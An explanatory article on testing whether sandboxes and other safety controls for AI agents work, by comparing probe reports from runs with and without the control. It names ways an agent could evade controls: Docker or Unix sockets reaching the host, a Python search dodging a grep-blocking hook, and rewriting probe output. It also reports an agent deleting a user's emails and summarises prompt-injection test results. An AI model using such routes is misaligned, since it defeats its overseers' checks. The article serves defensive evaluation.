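# Comparing Sandboxed and Unsandboxed Runs to Test Whether a Safety Control Changes Behaviour

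## What does it mean to run the same probe with and without a sandbox?

A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts a program's access to files, networks, processes and other resources. Software developers have long used sandboxes to run code they do not trust. People who test AI systems use them too, because an AI agent (a language model that carries out a task by issuing commands to a computer) may issue a command that does damage. A sandbox is one kind of safety control, a measure that limits what a system can do or cause. Other safety controls include filters on a model's output and monitors that watch an agent's actions.

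An evaluator who reports that a sandbox was active during a test usually relies on a configuration file or a status screen. Running the same probe with and without the sandbox gives more direct evidence. A probe is a fixed script or task used to record what the tested system can reach or what it does, and the structured record from one run is its report. The evaluator runs the probe in two conditions, called arms, with the sandbox active in the on arm and inactive in the off arm. The evaluator then makes a list, called a diff, of the entries that differ between the two reports.

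Software developers wanted tests of this kind before there were AI agents. After Mozilla developers sandboxed the part of the Firefox browser that handles network connections, they opened a ticket asking for a test to check that the sandbox was on. One of them explained that the test should find a sandbox whenever Firefox runs without the setting MOZ_DISABLE_SOCKET_PROCESS_SANDBOX=1. That setting turns the sandbox off, so it also provides the unsandboxed run for the comparison.

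Configuration files can mislead evaluators about whether a sandbox is sealed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) maintains Inspect, an open-source framework for testing AI models, and its guide *Sandboxing* gives an example. If the evaluator supplies no Compose file (the file that sets up the container in which commands run), Inspect generates one that cuts the container off from the network. A custom file, perhaps supplied only to raise a memory limit, replaces the generated one entirely. The sandbox is still on, but the container then has outbound internet access by default. Evaluators did make mistakes in 2026 about whether a test environment was sealed.

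### How a sandbox enforces its limits

Files and network connections are the obvious things to restrict. Processes, the programs running on the machine, also matter because a program that can see other processes may learn what they are doing or interfere with them. Environment variables, the named values a program inherits from whatever launched it, matter because developers often keep passwords and access tokens in them.

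Microsoft describes Unix sockets as channels between processes, usually with an address in the file system. It warns against confusing them with network sockets, because file permissions can secure a Unix socket, while a network socket needs a packet filter. A rule that blocks the internet may therefore leave Unix sockets open. This is a serious gap on many developers' machines, because background services accept commands through these sockets. Docker, a widely used program for running containers, is one such service, and AISI warns that access to its socket can give an agent access to the host, the machine on which the sandbox runs.

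The operating system usually enforces a sandbox's limits. An ordinary program accesses the disk and network through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which can carry out or refuse each request. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses bubblewrap for sandboxing on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. Seatbelt attaches rules to a process, and the kernel checks the process's requests against them. Bubblewrap gives the process a private view of the file system that contains only what the user has chosen to include. The limits also apply to any script or program that a command starts, including a probe script launched by the agent's command.

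The sandbox's rules determine what a probe can detect. Anthropic's sandbox allows reading and writing in the current working folder and blocks changes to files outside it. A probe that only tried to read files elsewhere might therefore succeed with or without the sandbox, even when the sandbox is working as intended. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that the sandbox's only route to the network is a Unix socket connected to a proxy, a program that relays traffic. A probe that lists sockets could find one that exists only when the sandbox is on.

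A virtual machine uses software to imitate a whole computer with its own kernel, and the host's files are absent unless someone shares them. A University of Cambridge guide to Docker's virtual-machine sandboxes lists what an agent inside cannot reach: host files outside the project, host processes, the host's own Docker service, and any environment variables or secrets that the user has not passed in. The agent can reach the project's files and, as far as the active policy allows, the network.

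Containers give weaker separation because they share the host's kernel. In November, the programmer Simon Willison released three prototypes that confine an agent's commands to the folders and hosts the user allows (Willison, 2026, *External sandboxes for coding agents*). One runs on WebAssembly, a format for programs that execute inside a restricted runtime, another uses Apple's containers, and the third uses QEMU, which emulates a computer. All three implement the same protocols, so a probe that tries folders and hosts should return much the same report from each, although the barriers differ a good deal in strength. In an earlier link post, Willison (2026) recommended Luis Cardoso's field guide to AI sandboxes, which begins with the difference between shared and separate kernels.

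### A probe for sandboxes

The security consultancy ControlPlane has published a tool for this kind of inspection called *sandbox-probe*. It runs a series of tasks to find the boundaries of the sandbox it is in, and reports which of the machine's resources it could reach. ControlPlane names two groups of tasks in its announcement, "baseline" and "ps" (also the name of the Unix command that lists running processes). It describes only one task in more detail, which searches the file system for Unix sockets.

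The announcement is undated, but in it ControlPlane refers to an incident "less than one month ago" in which OpenClaw, an AI agent, deleted the emails of Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta. The OECD's public database entry for that incident, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), is dated 23 February 2026, so the release falls between then and about 23 March.

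In a plain sandbox or a container, the user types the command that launches the tool. With a coding agent, the user asks the agent to run the command, and the agent should then ask for permission. The difference matters because a sandbox built into an agent may not cover commands the user types. Anthropic makes this point about its one-item check for Claude Code, in which the agent tries to create an empty file in the user's home folder. A command the user enters at the Claude Code prompt usually runs outside the sandbox, so it doesn't test the sandbox. The user should also decline if Claude asks to retry the failed command outside the sandbox.

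Even when the agent launches the probe, the result holds only for the route that the probe took. Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts the shell commands that Claude runs, but it does not cover everything else in a session. To put the agent's built-in tools, its MCP servers (helper programs that connect the agent to outside services) and its hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments) behind one boundary, Anthropic advises running the whole process inside a container or a similar wrapper. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, state that how to interpret evidence from a sandbox depends on the boundary of the experiment. They also propose a "weakest-link" rule, under which a claim about deploying a system can be no stronger than the weakest kind of evidence it needs. By that rule, a clean report from a shell command would not support a claim about an agent that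 also has a web-search tool outside the sandbox.

By default, sandbox-probe prints its report to the screen and also tries to write it to a file, report.json. ControlPlane explains that a sandbox may forbid writing files, in which case the user can still read the screen. The file is useful when the output is long. According to Inspect's documentation, its built-in sandboxes keep only the last 10 megabytes of a command's output by default and raise no error when they drop the rest, so AISI recommends writing long output to a file. If a report lost its opening entries, the diff would show many differences unrelated to access.

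ControlPlane states two limits. First, the tool's fast mode skips folders that take long to search and probably hold nothing of interest, such as those full of installed code packages, so it would miss a socket in one of them. Second, the tool does not guard against an agent that intercepts the output and rewrites it. A developer checking a product's default settings may have little reason to worry about this. An evaluator testing the agent's honesty has more reason, and would do better to collect the report by a route the agent cannot touch.

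ControlPlane also publishes "changelog reports", which use the tool to track changes in agents' sandboxes over time. Its announcement doesn't indicate that these include runs with the sandbox off, and the only example output it gives comes from Google's Gemini agent with its container sandbox enabled. Anyone who wants unsandboxed runs for comparison will probably need to do them themselves.

### Asking what a system can reach and asking what it does

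Sandbox-probe is an access probe, a fixed script that tests what can be reached. It tries the same things in the same order each time. This is still true when an agent launches it, provided that the agent runs the script and passes on its output without changing either.

A behavioural probe is a task given to an AI agent to record what the agent does. AISI's guide to Inspect contains a small example called file_probe. The evaluator places a file called bar.txt in a sandbox, gives a model a tool that lists the contents of a folder, and asks whether the file is there. The model may call the tool and read the result, or it may guess without looking, and its choice may vary between runs. A report on the probe therefore has to include the model's actions as well as its answer. With a more open task, such as freeing space on a disk, the report should also separate what the agent attempted from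 what it achieved, because a sandbox can stop a deletion without making the agent less inclined to attempt it.

In Inspect, a single setting switches between the two arms. The sandbox type "docker" sends commands to a container, while "local" is listed by AISI as the local file system with no sandbox. A type chosen for a whole evaluation overrides the one written into the task, so the task's code can stay the same. Other platforms offer degrees of isolation. On Hawk, the evaluation platform of the research organisation METR, users set a task to "standard" or "strict" and can mix the two within one set of tasks. A pair of runs at those settings compares looser isolation with tighter isolation, rather than a sandbox with no sandbox.

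AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that Inspect stays outside the sandbox and sends in the commands that the model requests, so the sandbox confines those commands rather than the model itself. Tools that do not pass through the sandbox, including Inspect's web search, work the same with or without it. A behavioural probe that relied only on web search could therefore give the same result in both runs, however strict the sandbox was.

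### A five-entry example

Suppose a developer keeps a project in one folder and runs a small access probe on it, first with the sandbox on and then with it off. The entries and results here are invented.

| Entry | On arm | Off arm | In the diff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write a file in the project folder | succeeds | succeeds | no |
| 2. Read the user's private login key | fails | succeeds | yes |
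| 3. Connect to example.com | fails | succeeds | yes |
| 4. Read the environment variable CLOUD_TOKEN | succeeds | succeeds | no |
| 5. Connect to the Docker socket | fails | succeeds | yes |

The diff consists of entries 2, 3 and 5. In each, the probe succeeded without the sandbox and failed with it. The developer hoped for this pattern, but it takes further reasoning to show that the sandbox caused it. Entry 1 is absent because the sandbox allows work in the project folder, as intended. Entry 4 is absent because the sandbox passes the developer's cloud token to any program inside it, which is a problem. Both full reports are worth keeping, since someone who read only the diff would miss this.

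A pair of runs can address whether the control was working and whether it changed behaviour. An access probe like this one directly addresses the first question. The second calls for a behavioural probe, with the agent itself working in both arms. A sandbox can work without changing behaviour. An agent that never tries to leave the project folder may act identically in both arms, although the sandbox would have stopped it if it had tried. Another agent, given the same task and the same working sandbox, may be refused access and then give up, look for a way around the refusal, or ask the user for permission to try again outside the sandbox.

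## Why does switching only the sandbox isolate its effect?

In the invented five-entry example, the probe read the user's login key with the sandbox off and failed to read it with the sandbox on. If the developer credits the sandbox with that failure, they are claiming that the probe would have read the key in that same run if the sandbox had been off. Nobody can observe that outcome, so the off arm serves as a substitute. It is a good substitute only if nothing else that matters changed along with the sandbox.

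In statistical notation, Y is the result of one probe item, which is 1 if the probe reached the resource and 0 if it did not. Y(1) is the result with the control on, and Y(0) is the result with it off, so the number in brackets gives the arm, not the result. The control's effect on that item is Y(1) − Y(0). For the login key, this is 0 − 1 = −1, so the sandbox removed access. For the cloud token, which the probe could read in both arms, it is 1 − 1 = 0.

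Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, credits this approach to the statistician Donald Rubin. He calls the impossibility of observing both results on the same unit the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". Here the unit is a machine in a particular state at a particular moment. Holland also insists that an effect is always relative to some alternative, so the evaluator has to define "off". It could mean running the probe in the same container with its network rules removed, or running it directly on the host, and the two may give different effects.

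### Why a script comes closer than an agent

Holland uses a light switch as an example of a case where the problem hardly matters. Most people would say they know what the light does with the switch up and with it down, because they can try both. This assumes that the result does not depend on when the test happens, which Holland calls temporal stability, and that the first test does not affect the second, which Holland calls causal transience. If the light had been flickering on its own beforehand, people would learn much less from trying the switch once each way.

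A fixed script run on a restored snapshot comes close to the light switch example. A snapshot is a saved copy of a machine's state, and restoring it before each run removes whatever the previous run left on that machine. For an item such as reading a local file, the evaluator can reasonably treat the two runs as Y(1) and Y(0) for one unit. This is less reasonable for items that depend on the outside world, because a snapshot of a laptop does not include example.com, which may be down during one run and up during the other. Holland says that assumptions of this kind are strictly untestable, though careful work can make them plausible.

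Isolating the sandbox's effect is harder with an AI agent, because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random. Turning the randomness down doesn't entirely remove it. In Braintrust's *Behavior scoring vs output scoring for coding agents* (2026), a model that graded agents' runs changed its count by one task on a second pass, even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to make output repeatable. Even if an agent were perfectly repeatable, everything it does after the sandbox refuses a command may differ, because it reads an error message it would not otherwise have seen.

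The evaluator observes how often an agent does something with the control on and how often with it off. From these, the evaluator estimates the average effect, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], where E stands for the average over many runs. Holland calls this the statistical solution. It doesn't give the effect in any single run, and opposite effects can cancel out in the average. Suppose that on one task an agent deletes files in 8 of 10 runs without the sandbox and 2 of 10 with it, while on another task it deletes files in 2 of 10 runs without the sandbox and 8 of 10 with it. The average effect over the two tasks is zero, although the sandbox changed behaviour a lot on both. This is a good reason to compare sandboxed and unsandboxed runs on each task before averaging across tasks.

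### Four outcomes for one item

An item on a fixed script can come out in four ways.

| Off arm | On arm | What the pair suggests |
|---|---|---|
| reached | blocked | The control blocks this item |
| reached | reached | The control is absent, or does not cover this item |
| failed | failed | Nothing about the control |
| failed | reached | Something else differs between the arms |

Only the first row supports the control. It does not prove that the control works, because a network outage during the run with the sandbox on would produce the same result. If the probe reaches the item again in a third run with the sandbox off, an outage could explain the results only if it began and ended between the two successful probes.

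When the probe reaches an item in both arms, the other items help to explain why. In the five-entry example, the sandbox blocked three attempts, so it was running but did not cover the cloud token. If the probe had reached all five items in both arms, the developer would have reason to suspect that the switch did nothing. Some actions, such as writing to the project folder, should succeed in both arms.

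An item that fails in both arms provides no evidence about the sandbox's effect. The file may not exist, the script may have a typo in the path, or the operating system's ordinary permissions may forbid the read. The sandbox might well have blocked the attempt too, but the attempt also fails without it.

In the last row, the sandbox appears to grant access. Occasionally it does, because some sandboxes bring in their own sockets. Otherwise, the evaluator should look for a second change between the runs, such as a different user account or a server that came back online. Deleting the entry as an oddity would be a mistake, because whatever produced it may also have affected the items that came out as hoped.

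### Why a check with the sandbox on is weak

Many sandbox checks run only the on arm. OpenParallax, which sandboxes its own AI agent, has the agent try several forbidden operations once the sandbox is in place. According to OpenParallax's *Canary Probe Verification*, the sandbox counts as verified when every applicable attempt is blocked. This is better than trusting a configuration file because, as OpenParallax points out, a sandbox can fail silently. But without an off arm, the first and third rows of the table look identical.

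One of the Linux attempts, for example, is to read /etc/shadow, which holds scrambled versions of users' passwords and which normally only the administrator can read. If the agent runs under an ordinary account, the read fails with or without a sandbox, and OpenParallax counts any permission error as "blocked". Trying to write a file to /tmp is a much better test, since nearly any program can write there unless something stops it.

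Skipped attempts don't count against verification either. On Windows, OpenParallax skips the file and network attempts because the mechanism it uses there cannot restrict file or network access. One blocked attempt to start a second program is still enough for the status "sandboxed".

An arm with the sandbox off would be easy to add. OpenParallax warns that running the attempts before the sandbox is in place produces "unsandboxed" results, which are what a comparison needs. On an ordinary Linux account, that early run should return "partial" instead, because the attempt to read /etc/shadow would fail while other attempts succeeded. The user would then know to replace that attempt.

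A missing file can mislead in the same way. Collabnix's Docker tutorial *The Isolation Proof* has the reader enter a sandbox and try to print ~/.aws/credentials, the file where Amazon's cloud tools keep access keys. The result is "No such file or directory". That proves nothing if the host has no such file either, and many people have never used Amazon's cloud. The tutorial also tells the reader to run the command on the host, but instead of showing the output it gives only the comment "still here".

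The two commands also refer to different files, because the tilde stands for the current user's home folder, which is /home/agent inside the sandbox and /Users/ajeetraina on the tutorial's Mac. A new Linux user's home folder would contain no Amazon keys even if the sandbox exposed the whole Mac. The probe should use the full path, /Users/ajeetraina/.aws/credentials, in both places. Collabnix lists the contents of /Users/ajeetraina from inside the sandbox and finds only the project folder and one other file. This is decent evidence that ordinary folders such as Documents are absent, but a plain `ls` leaves out names that begin with a dot, so it would not have shown .aws even if it were there.

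An evaluator could also make the reverse mistake. The tutorial's sandbox contains a Docker socket at /var/run/docker.sock. A probe that only checked whether it could connect to that path might record "reached" in both arms, and the evaluator might conclude that the sandbox exposes the host's Docker service. Collabnix explains that the sandbox's socket belongs to a separate Docker service in the virtual machine. The evaluator could tell the two services apart by asking each to list its containers.

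### Positive controls and assay sensitivity

Evaluators usually deal with a missing file by adding one as a positive control, which is a probe item known to succeed when nothing blocks it. Its success shows that the probe can detect access. Before taking the snapshot, the evaluator might place a file containing a random string outside the project folder, start a small web server on the host, and set a dummy environment variable. The probe should find all three in the off arm. If it misses one, the evaluator repairs the probe before drawing any conclusion from the on arm. The random string also solves the problem of the two home folders, because the probe can report the string instead of only reporting that a file with the right name exists.

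Drug trials face the same difficulty. FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), international guidance developed by regulators and drug companies, defines assay sensitivity as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. If a new drug does no better than a placebo, either the drug doesn't work or the trial could not have detected its effect. If the trial does find a difference, that difference demonstrates assay sensitivity. The same reasoning applies to the first row of the table, since a probe that reached a file in one arm but not the other can evidently distinguish the two situations.

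FDA recommends adding a third arm to placebo trials, in which patients take a drug already known to work, to help interpret a result that shows no difference between the new drug and the placebo. If the known drug beats the placebo and the new one does not, the trial could detect an effect and the new drug is probably ineffective. An evaluator can similarly add an arm with a restriction that cannot fail, such as a virtual machine with no network adapter. This arm would reveal whether the probe reports access even when there is none, an error that a planted file would not catch.

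Such probes are easy to write by accident. When the Docker tutorial's sandbox refuses a connection to an Amazon address, it replies "Blocked by network policy". A script that counted any reply as a connection would record this refusal as a success and put the item in the "reached in both" row. The arm with no network adapter would get no reply, and the mismatch would suggest that the script was at fault. The wording of the refusal is also useful because it names the policy that stopped the request, which a plain failure does not.

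FDA also points out that researchers have a strong reason to avoid errors in a trial meant to show a difference, because most errors make the difference harder to see. In a trial meant to show that two treatments are similar, the same errors can help, so the pressure to avoid them is weaker. That pressure is also weaker when an evaluator checks only the on arm of a sandbox test, because typing errors, missing tools and servers that are down all produce "blocked", the result the evaluator was hoping for. With an off arm and positive controls, those errors appear as items that fail in both arms, and the evaluator loses evidence by leaving them in.

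With the sandbox on, the test also needs an action that should succeed. If the script crashes at startup because the sandbox lacks some library, every attempt fails and the sandbox appears to block everything it should. Entry 1 in the invented example, writing to the project folder, guards against this mistake.

### Keeping everything else the same

Holland finds nearly the same definition of an effect in John Stuart Mill, who in 1843 described comparing two instances that have "every circumstance in common save one". In a sandbox comparison, both arms therefore need the same probe script, run with the same options, and the same versions of the operating system, the agent and the model. If one arm ran sandbox-probe with the fast option and the other ran a full search, the results would differ for reasons unrelated to the sandbox.

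Keeping the model the same can take some care. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes blocking filters that can pass a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer. In one external test of resistance to attack, about half of the coding runs switched models this way. If the filters had been active in only one arm, the comparison would have been partly between two models. Anthropic checked whether the switch affected the results. Attacks succeeded at about the same rate with both models, in 1 of 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 answered and 4 of 5,471 that Fable 5.1 answered.

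The starting state matters because one run can alter the next, an effect called carry-over. If an agent copies the login key into the project folder during an unsandboxed run, it can read the key there in a later sandboxed run, and the sandbox will appear to have failed. Restoring a snapshot between runs prevents this if the snapshot includes the project folder. In the Docker tutorial, the host and the sandbox share that folder, so resetting only the sandbox would leave the copied key in place. Restoring a snapshot also can't undo anything the agent did on someone else's server.

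Even the report file can carry over from one run to the next. Suppose the unsandboxed run goes first and ControlPlane's tool writes its results to report.json. If the sandbox then forbids writing, the file still holds those results after the sandboxed run has finished. An evaluator who opened it would compare the unsandboxed report with itself and find no difference. Giving each run its own file name, or deleting the old file first, avoids the problem.

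Run order matters when conditions change over time. A remote service may slow down over the afternoon, or a provider may update a model between Monday and Thursday. Suppose the evaluator does four runs, and a measurement rises by d from each run to the next for reasons unrelated to the sandbox.

| Order of runs | Average position, off | Average position, on | False effect from drift |
|---|---|---|---|
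| off, off, on, on | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2d |
| off, on, off, on | 2 | 3 | d |
| off, on, on, off | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

If drift is steady, alternating off and on runs halves the error compared with doing all the off runs first, and reversing the order in the second pair removes it. Drift isn't always steady, so with many runs it is safer to randomise the order. Holland explains that randomisation makes it plausible that the arm is independent of everything else that might affect the result, so the difference between the two observed averages estimates the average effect. It doesn't make the arms identical in any particular experiment, and it doesn't prevent carry-over. An evaluator who reuses an off report from last month has neither randomised nor alternated. The FDA calls the medical equivalent a historical control and considers it usable only in unusual circumstances.

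### When the control defines the outcome

An experiment can meet all these conditions and still have a result that was certain in advance. Braintrust, a company that makes tools for testing AI systems, gave a coding agent 30 bug-fixing tasks and a rule to find code only with a supplied search tool, never with ordinary commands such as grep and find. All the arms used the same model. One arm had the rule only as an instruction. A second also removed the agent's built-in search and file-reading tools, and a third added a hook, a script that blocked any command containing grep, find or similar tools.

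The agent kept to the rule on 23 of 30 tasks with the instruction alone, on 18 with the tools removed, and on all 30 with the hook. Braintrust points out that the hook blocks the same commands that the scorer counts, so that arm "always scores 100%". The agent's inclination to break the rule therefore doesn't affect the score. An agent could also break the rule undetected by searching the folders with a short Python program, because the hook and the automatic scorer both look for a fixed list of commands.

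Attempts are a better measure of whether the hook changed behaviour. In the hook arm, the agent tried a forbidden kind of command on 9 of the 30 tasks and the hook stopped it. That count is not directly comparable with the 7 tasks on which the agent broke the rule under the instruction alone, because the hook also blocked grep when the agent was only filtering text it already had, which the scorer allowed. To compare attempts properly, Braintrust would need to apply one definition to the commands in every arm, whether or not they ran. Counting blocked attempts as violations makes a large difference to the results. An early version of Braintrust's second scorer, a language model that read the agent's commands, counted them this way and gave the hook arm 53%.

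The hook arm also differs from the instruction-only arm in two ways, because it adds the hook and removes the built-in tools. Comparing it with the second arm, which also lacks those tools, isolates the hook's effect.

An access probe avoids this flaw as a test of whether the sandbox works. The probe attempts the forbidden read, the kernel allows or refuses it, and a broken sandbox would produce a different result. The flaw appears when an evaluator treats the same result as evidence of the agent's restraint.

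### A published comparison

AI developers sometimes publish comparisons of this kind in system cards, which report how they tested a model before release. Anthropic's May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. The control in these tests is a set of safeguards, including detectors trained on the model's internal activity, rather than a sandbox, but the comparison follows the same logic and can go wrong in the same ways.

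For the browser test, professional attackers prepared injections for 129 web environments, and the agent made ten attempts in each. With the model's extended reasoning on, the injections succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without the safeguards and 0.5% with them. With extended reasoning off, they succeeded in 17.8% without the safeguards and none with them. Anthropic kept the two reasoning settings separate, so neither comparison mixes a change in reasoning with the change in safeguards.

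The test meets several of the conditions. The high attack success rate in the off arm shows that the attacks can work, so the test has assay sensitivity. A program inside each environment checks whether an injection succeeded, so success is measured independently of the detectors. The attackers developed the injections against an earlier model, Opus 4.7. This does not favour either arm, but attacks tailored to the safeguarded Opus 4.8 might succeed more than 0.5% of the time.

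Anthropic counts successes as a share of the injections that the model viewed, because some runs never reach the page with the attack. If the safeguards affect how far the agent gets, the success rates with and without them describe different sets of attempts. The share of environments in which at least one attempt succeeded is easier to interpret, and it fell from 62.8% (81 of 129) to 3.9% (5 of 129). The choice of denominator is unlikely to explain a fall that large. The browser results lack an item that should succeed in both arms. Safeguards that halted every session would stop every attack too, so a reader would also want the success rate on harmless tasks with the safeguards on. Anthropic does not give the order of the runs for the browser test either.

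Other results in the card fall into the less helpful rows of the table. In the coding test, attacks on another model, Claude Mythos Preview, never succeeded when its reasoning was on, with or without safeguards. This is a good result for the model, but it doesn't show what the safeguards add.

The computer-use test, in which the model operates a graphical desktop, used 14 test cases and gave an automated attacker 200 tries at each. For Opus 4.8 with reasoning on, the share of cases in which at least one try succeeded rose from 50.0% without safeguards to 57.1% with them. Anthropic traces the rise to a single case, which went from 0 successes in 200 tries to 1, and reports no statistically significant change. The rise is most likely due to chance. The attacker also adapts its attacks to the model's responses, so the attacks may have differed between the runs with and without safeguards.

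## How should the two reports be compared?

A probe may print thousands of lines, and an ordinary text comparison of two reports can mark nearly all of them as different. Timestamps, process numbers and the random names of temporary folders change between runs. The order of the lines can also change, because two checks that run at the same time may finish in either order. These three invented entries show the problem.

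| Off report | On report | After cleaning (off, on) |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:11 [4127] wrote /tmp/probe-x8f2/a.txt | 14:09:45 [388] wrote /tmp/probe-k1qz/a.txt | reached, reached |
| 14:02:12 [4127] read /home/mia/planted.txt | 14:09:46 [388] no such file: /home/mia/planted.txt | reached, denied |
| 14:02:19 [4131] example.com replied | 14:09:51 [391] example.com timed out | reached, unknown |

A text comparison marks all three lines. Only the second is good evidence that the sandbox blocked something, and the third needs another look.

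### Turning two text files into a diff

The evaluator first fixes a schema, the set of fields that every entry must have. For an access probe, these can be the resource's type and name, the action, the outcome and the raw message returned. The schema should also require an entry for every attempt the probe planned, including those it skipped or did not finish. ControlPlane's sandbox-probe lets the user leave out whole groups of tasks, so if a socket is missing from one report, the sandbox may have hidden it or the probe may not have checked for it.

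The next step is normalisation, which replaces values that change in every run with fixed ones. A short script can drop the timestamps and process numbers and write TEMP for the random part of a temporary path. It is better still to stop a value from varying at all. Software developers face the same problem when they want two builds of a program to be identical. Reproducible Builds' *Adding build variance* lists the machine's load, hostname, user name and build path among the factors that vary. The same project's *Reproducibility Troubleshooting* gives remedies for common differences. If two builds contain different dates, for example, the developer can fix the date by setting the variable SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH. Whoever writes a probe can likewise give its temporary folder a fixed name.

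An evaluator shouldn't copy another field's list of things to ignore, though. Reproducible Builds also cleans up changed file permissions inside zip archives, but in a sandbox comparison a changed permission may be the finding. Normalisation can also hide a difference by merging two things that only look alike. For example, a script that replaced both home folders in the Docker tutorial with HOME would treat two different files as the same one.

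After cleaning, the script sorts the entries, matches those with the same resource type, name and action, and compares only their outcomes. Unmatched entries stay in the diff for a person to examine. With an AI agent, the evaluator should also keep a record of the original order, because sorting hides whether the agent looked for another route before or after a refusal.

### Reached, denied or unknown

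*SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) presents 51 tests for environments that run code written by language models, and applies them to Dyff, an open-source platform for evaluating AI systems. Each test returns one of three results. "Accessed" means that the code ran and returned the expected outcome. "Denied" means that there was a permission error or that the code did not return the expected outcome. "Unknown" means that the evaluator cannot determine what happened.

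The second part of that definition is too broad, because a test that fails due to a typo also doesn't return the expected outcome. On Dyff, the test that reads temperature, fan and battery sensors came out as Denied. The sandbox may have refused access, or the cloud machine may have had no sensors that the test could read. The published results for Dyff contain no Unknown entries.

Unsandboxed runs make some of the other denials much more convincing. Dyff blocked all eight kinds of external communication, including web requests and email, but Rabin and colleagues found that all eight succeeded on a research laptop. Attempts to restart or shut down the machine also failed on Dyff and succeeded on the laptop. The tests can therefore detect access, although a laptop differs from a cloud container in many ways besides the sandbox.

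A stricter rule is to record "denied" only when there is positive evidence of a refusal. The evaluator can decide how to classify the common cases before the first run.

| What the probe receives | Classification |
|---|---|
| The random string from a planted file | reached |
| A permission error or a message naming the policy | denied |
| "No such file", for a planted file that the evaluator can still see from the host | denied |
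| "No such file", for any other path | unknown |
| A connection that times out | unknown |
| A crash, a missing tool or a skipped attempt | unknown |

The third row is necessary because many sandboxes hide files instead of refusing to open them. A timeout is harder to classify because it can come from an overloaded server or from a sandbox blocking the connection, since some packet filters discard requests silently. Repeating the attempt in both arms usually shows which one caused it.

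Counting unknown results as denied inflates the sandbox's apparent effect. Suppose the probe reaches 20 items with the sandbox off. With it on, 15 of those items are denied and 5 are unknown. The sandbox blocked between 15 and 20 of the items, or 75% to 100%, but counting the unknowns as denied would give a figure of 100%.

Software testers have long kept such results separate. The free-software project GNU documents a category, from the POSIX 1003.3 testing standard, for tests with indeterminate results. A person must resolve each of these to a pass or a fail before the run counts as finished. GNU's test runner also has an "unsupported" result for tests that need something the operating system lacks. This would suit a probe that calls ping in a container without ping installed.

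The schema should also mark results that the probe inferred without attempting the action. To avoid damage, Rabin and colleagues checked whether the code had permission to change a file, but didn't change it, and used harmless substitutes for the most dangerous operations. They acknowledge that a substitute's result doesn't guarantee the same result for the real action. A sandbox might allow one and block the other.

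Totals can mislead even when every entry is correct. Rabin and colleagues' search of the Dyff container found 5,901 writable files in 1,272 directories, but the code could write only in /proc and /tmp. On Linux, /proc mainly holds information about running processes, so a second run with the same settings would probably give a different total. Comparing the lists of writable top-level folders avoids counting these differences.

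### Writing down the expected differences

Before running the probe, the evaluator writes down which entries the sandbox should change and which it should leave alone. In the five-entry example, the developer would have expected the sandbox to block the login key, example.com, the cloud token and the Docker socket, and to allow writing in the project folder. Checking the diff against this list shows that the cloud token is missing from the diff.

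The check can also reveal unexpected differences. Some have an innocent explanation, such as a socket that the sandbox creates for its own proxy, and the evaluator can add these to the list for the next comparison. The list should be written first because almost any result can seem reasonable in hindsight. For example, an evaluator who finds that the cloud token is readable may decide that the sandbox was never supposed to hide it.

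Apache Magpie's *sandbox-lint* uses a list of this kind, a baseline called expected.json, to check Claude Code's settings file. This can catch a bad setting quickly, but it doesn't test enforcement. For OpenCode, another coding agent, Apache Magpie has no baseline and checks the permission policy against general rules instead. An evaluator can also check a probe's report against general rules. A rule such as "the probe reads no file in the home folder outside the project" also covers files that nobody thought to list.

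Expected and actual results should be in separate columns. GNU's test runner labels expected failures differently from new ones. POSIX has no label for expected failures, so a test that unexpectedly succeeds is recorded as an ordinary pass, which GNU points out makes a pass more ambiguous. Separate columns keep a known gap in the sandbox visible and let the evaluator notice when an update closes it.

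### Comparing malware in a sandbox and on an ordinary machine

Malware researchers had worked out much of this method by 2014. They run a suspicious program in a sandbox that records what it does. Some malware hides its harmful behaviour when it detects the sandbox, so they also run the program somewhere else and look for differences. Their sandboxes are mainly meant to observe programs rather than confine them, but the two records are just as hard to compare.

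*Efficient Detection of Split Personalities in Malware* (Balzarotti, Cova and colleagues, 2010) describes a tool that compares a program's behaviour in an analysis sandbox with its behaviour on a reference host. A program can behave differently in two runs simply because a server replies differently or the clock has changed, so the tool records the program's system calls (its requests to the operating system) and the answers on the reference host. When the program runs again in the sandbox, the tool gives it the recorded answers whenever it reads from the file system, the network, the clock or the registry, where Windows keeps settings. Requests for memory still go to the real operating system, because the program would probably crash if it were given a recorded address where no memory had been allocated.

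Small timing differences could still add or remove a system call. The tool kept short lists of calls that appeared in only one run and deleted most old entries as the program continued. It reported a deviation only if one of the lists filled up.

The recorded answers made a large difference. Balzarotti and colleagues took ten malware samples known to contain no checks for a virtual machine and ran them on two systems with the same version of Windows. Five of the ten appeared to behave differently without the recorded answers, but none did when the answers were used. As something like a positive control, the team also added a different virtual-machine check to each of six copies of a known malicious program, and the tool flagged all six.

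An evaluator testing a sandbox can replay recorded answers only for inputs that the sandbox is meant to leave alone, such as replies from a permitted web service. If the probe asked for the login key in the on arm and received the contents recorded in the off arm, the sandbox would appear to have blocked nothing.

### Distances within and between sandboxes

Lindorfer, Kolbitsch and Milani Comparetti (2011), in *Detecting Environment-Sensitive Malware*, repeated the runs instead of replaying the inputs. Their tool, Disarm, ran each sample three times in each of four sandboxes. It reduced every run to a behaviour profile, a set of actions on named resources, each flagged as a success or failure.

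Disarm normalised the profiles in several steps:

- It removed actions that also appeared when harmless programs such as Notepad started.
- It replaced user names, hardware identifiers and folder names that depended on the language of Windows.
- If repeated runs in one sandbox created files with the same folder and extension but different names, it treated the names as random and replaced them with one token.
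- It merged repeated actions, so that changing every program file in a folder counted as one behaviour.
- It ignored actions that would have been impossible or unnecessary in the other Windows installation, such as deleting a file that existed in only one of them.

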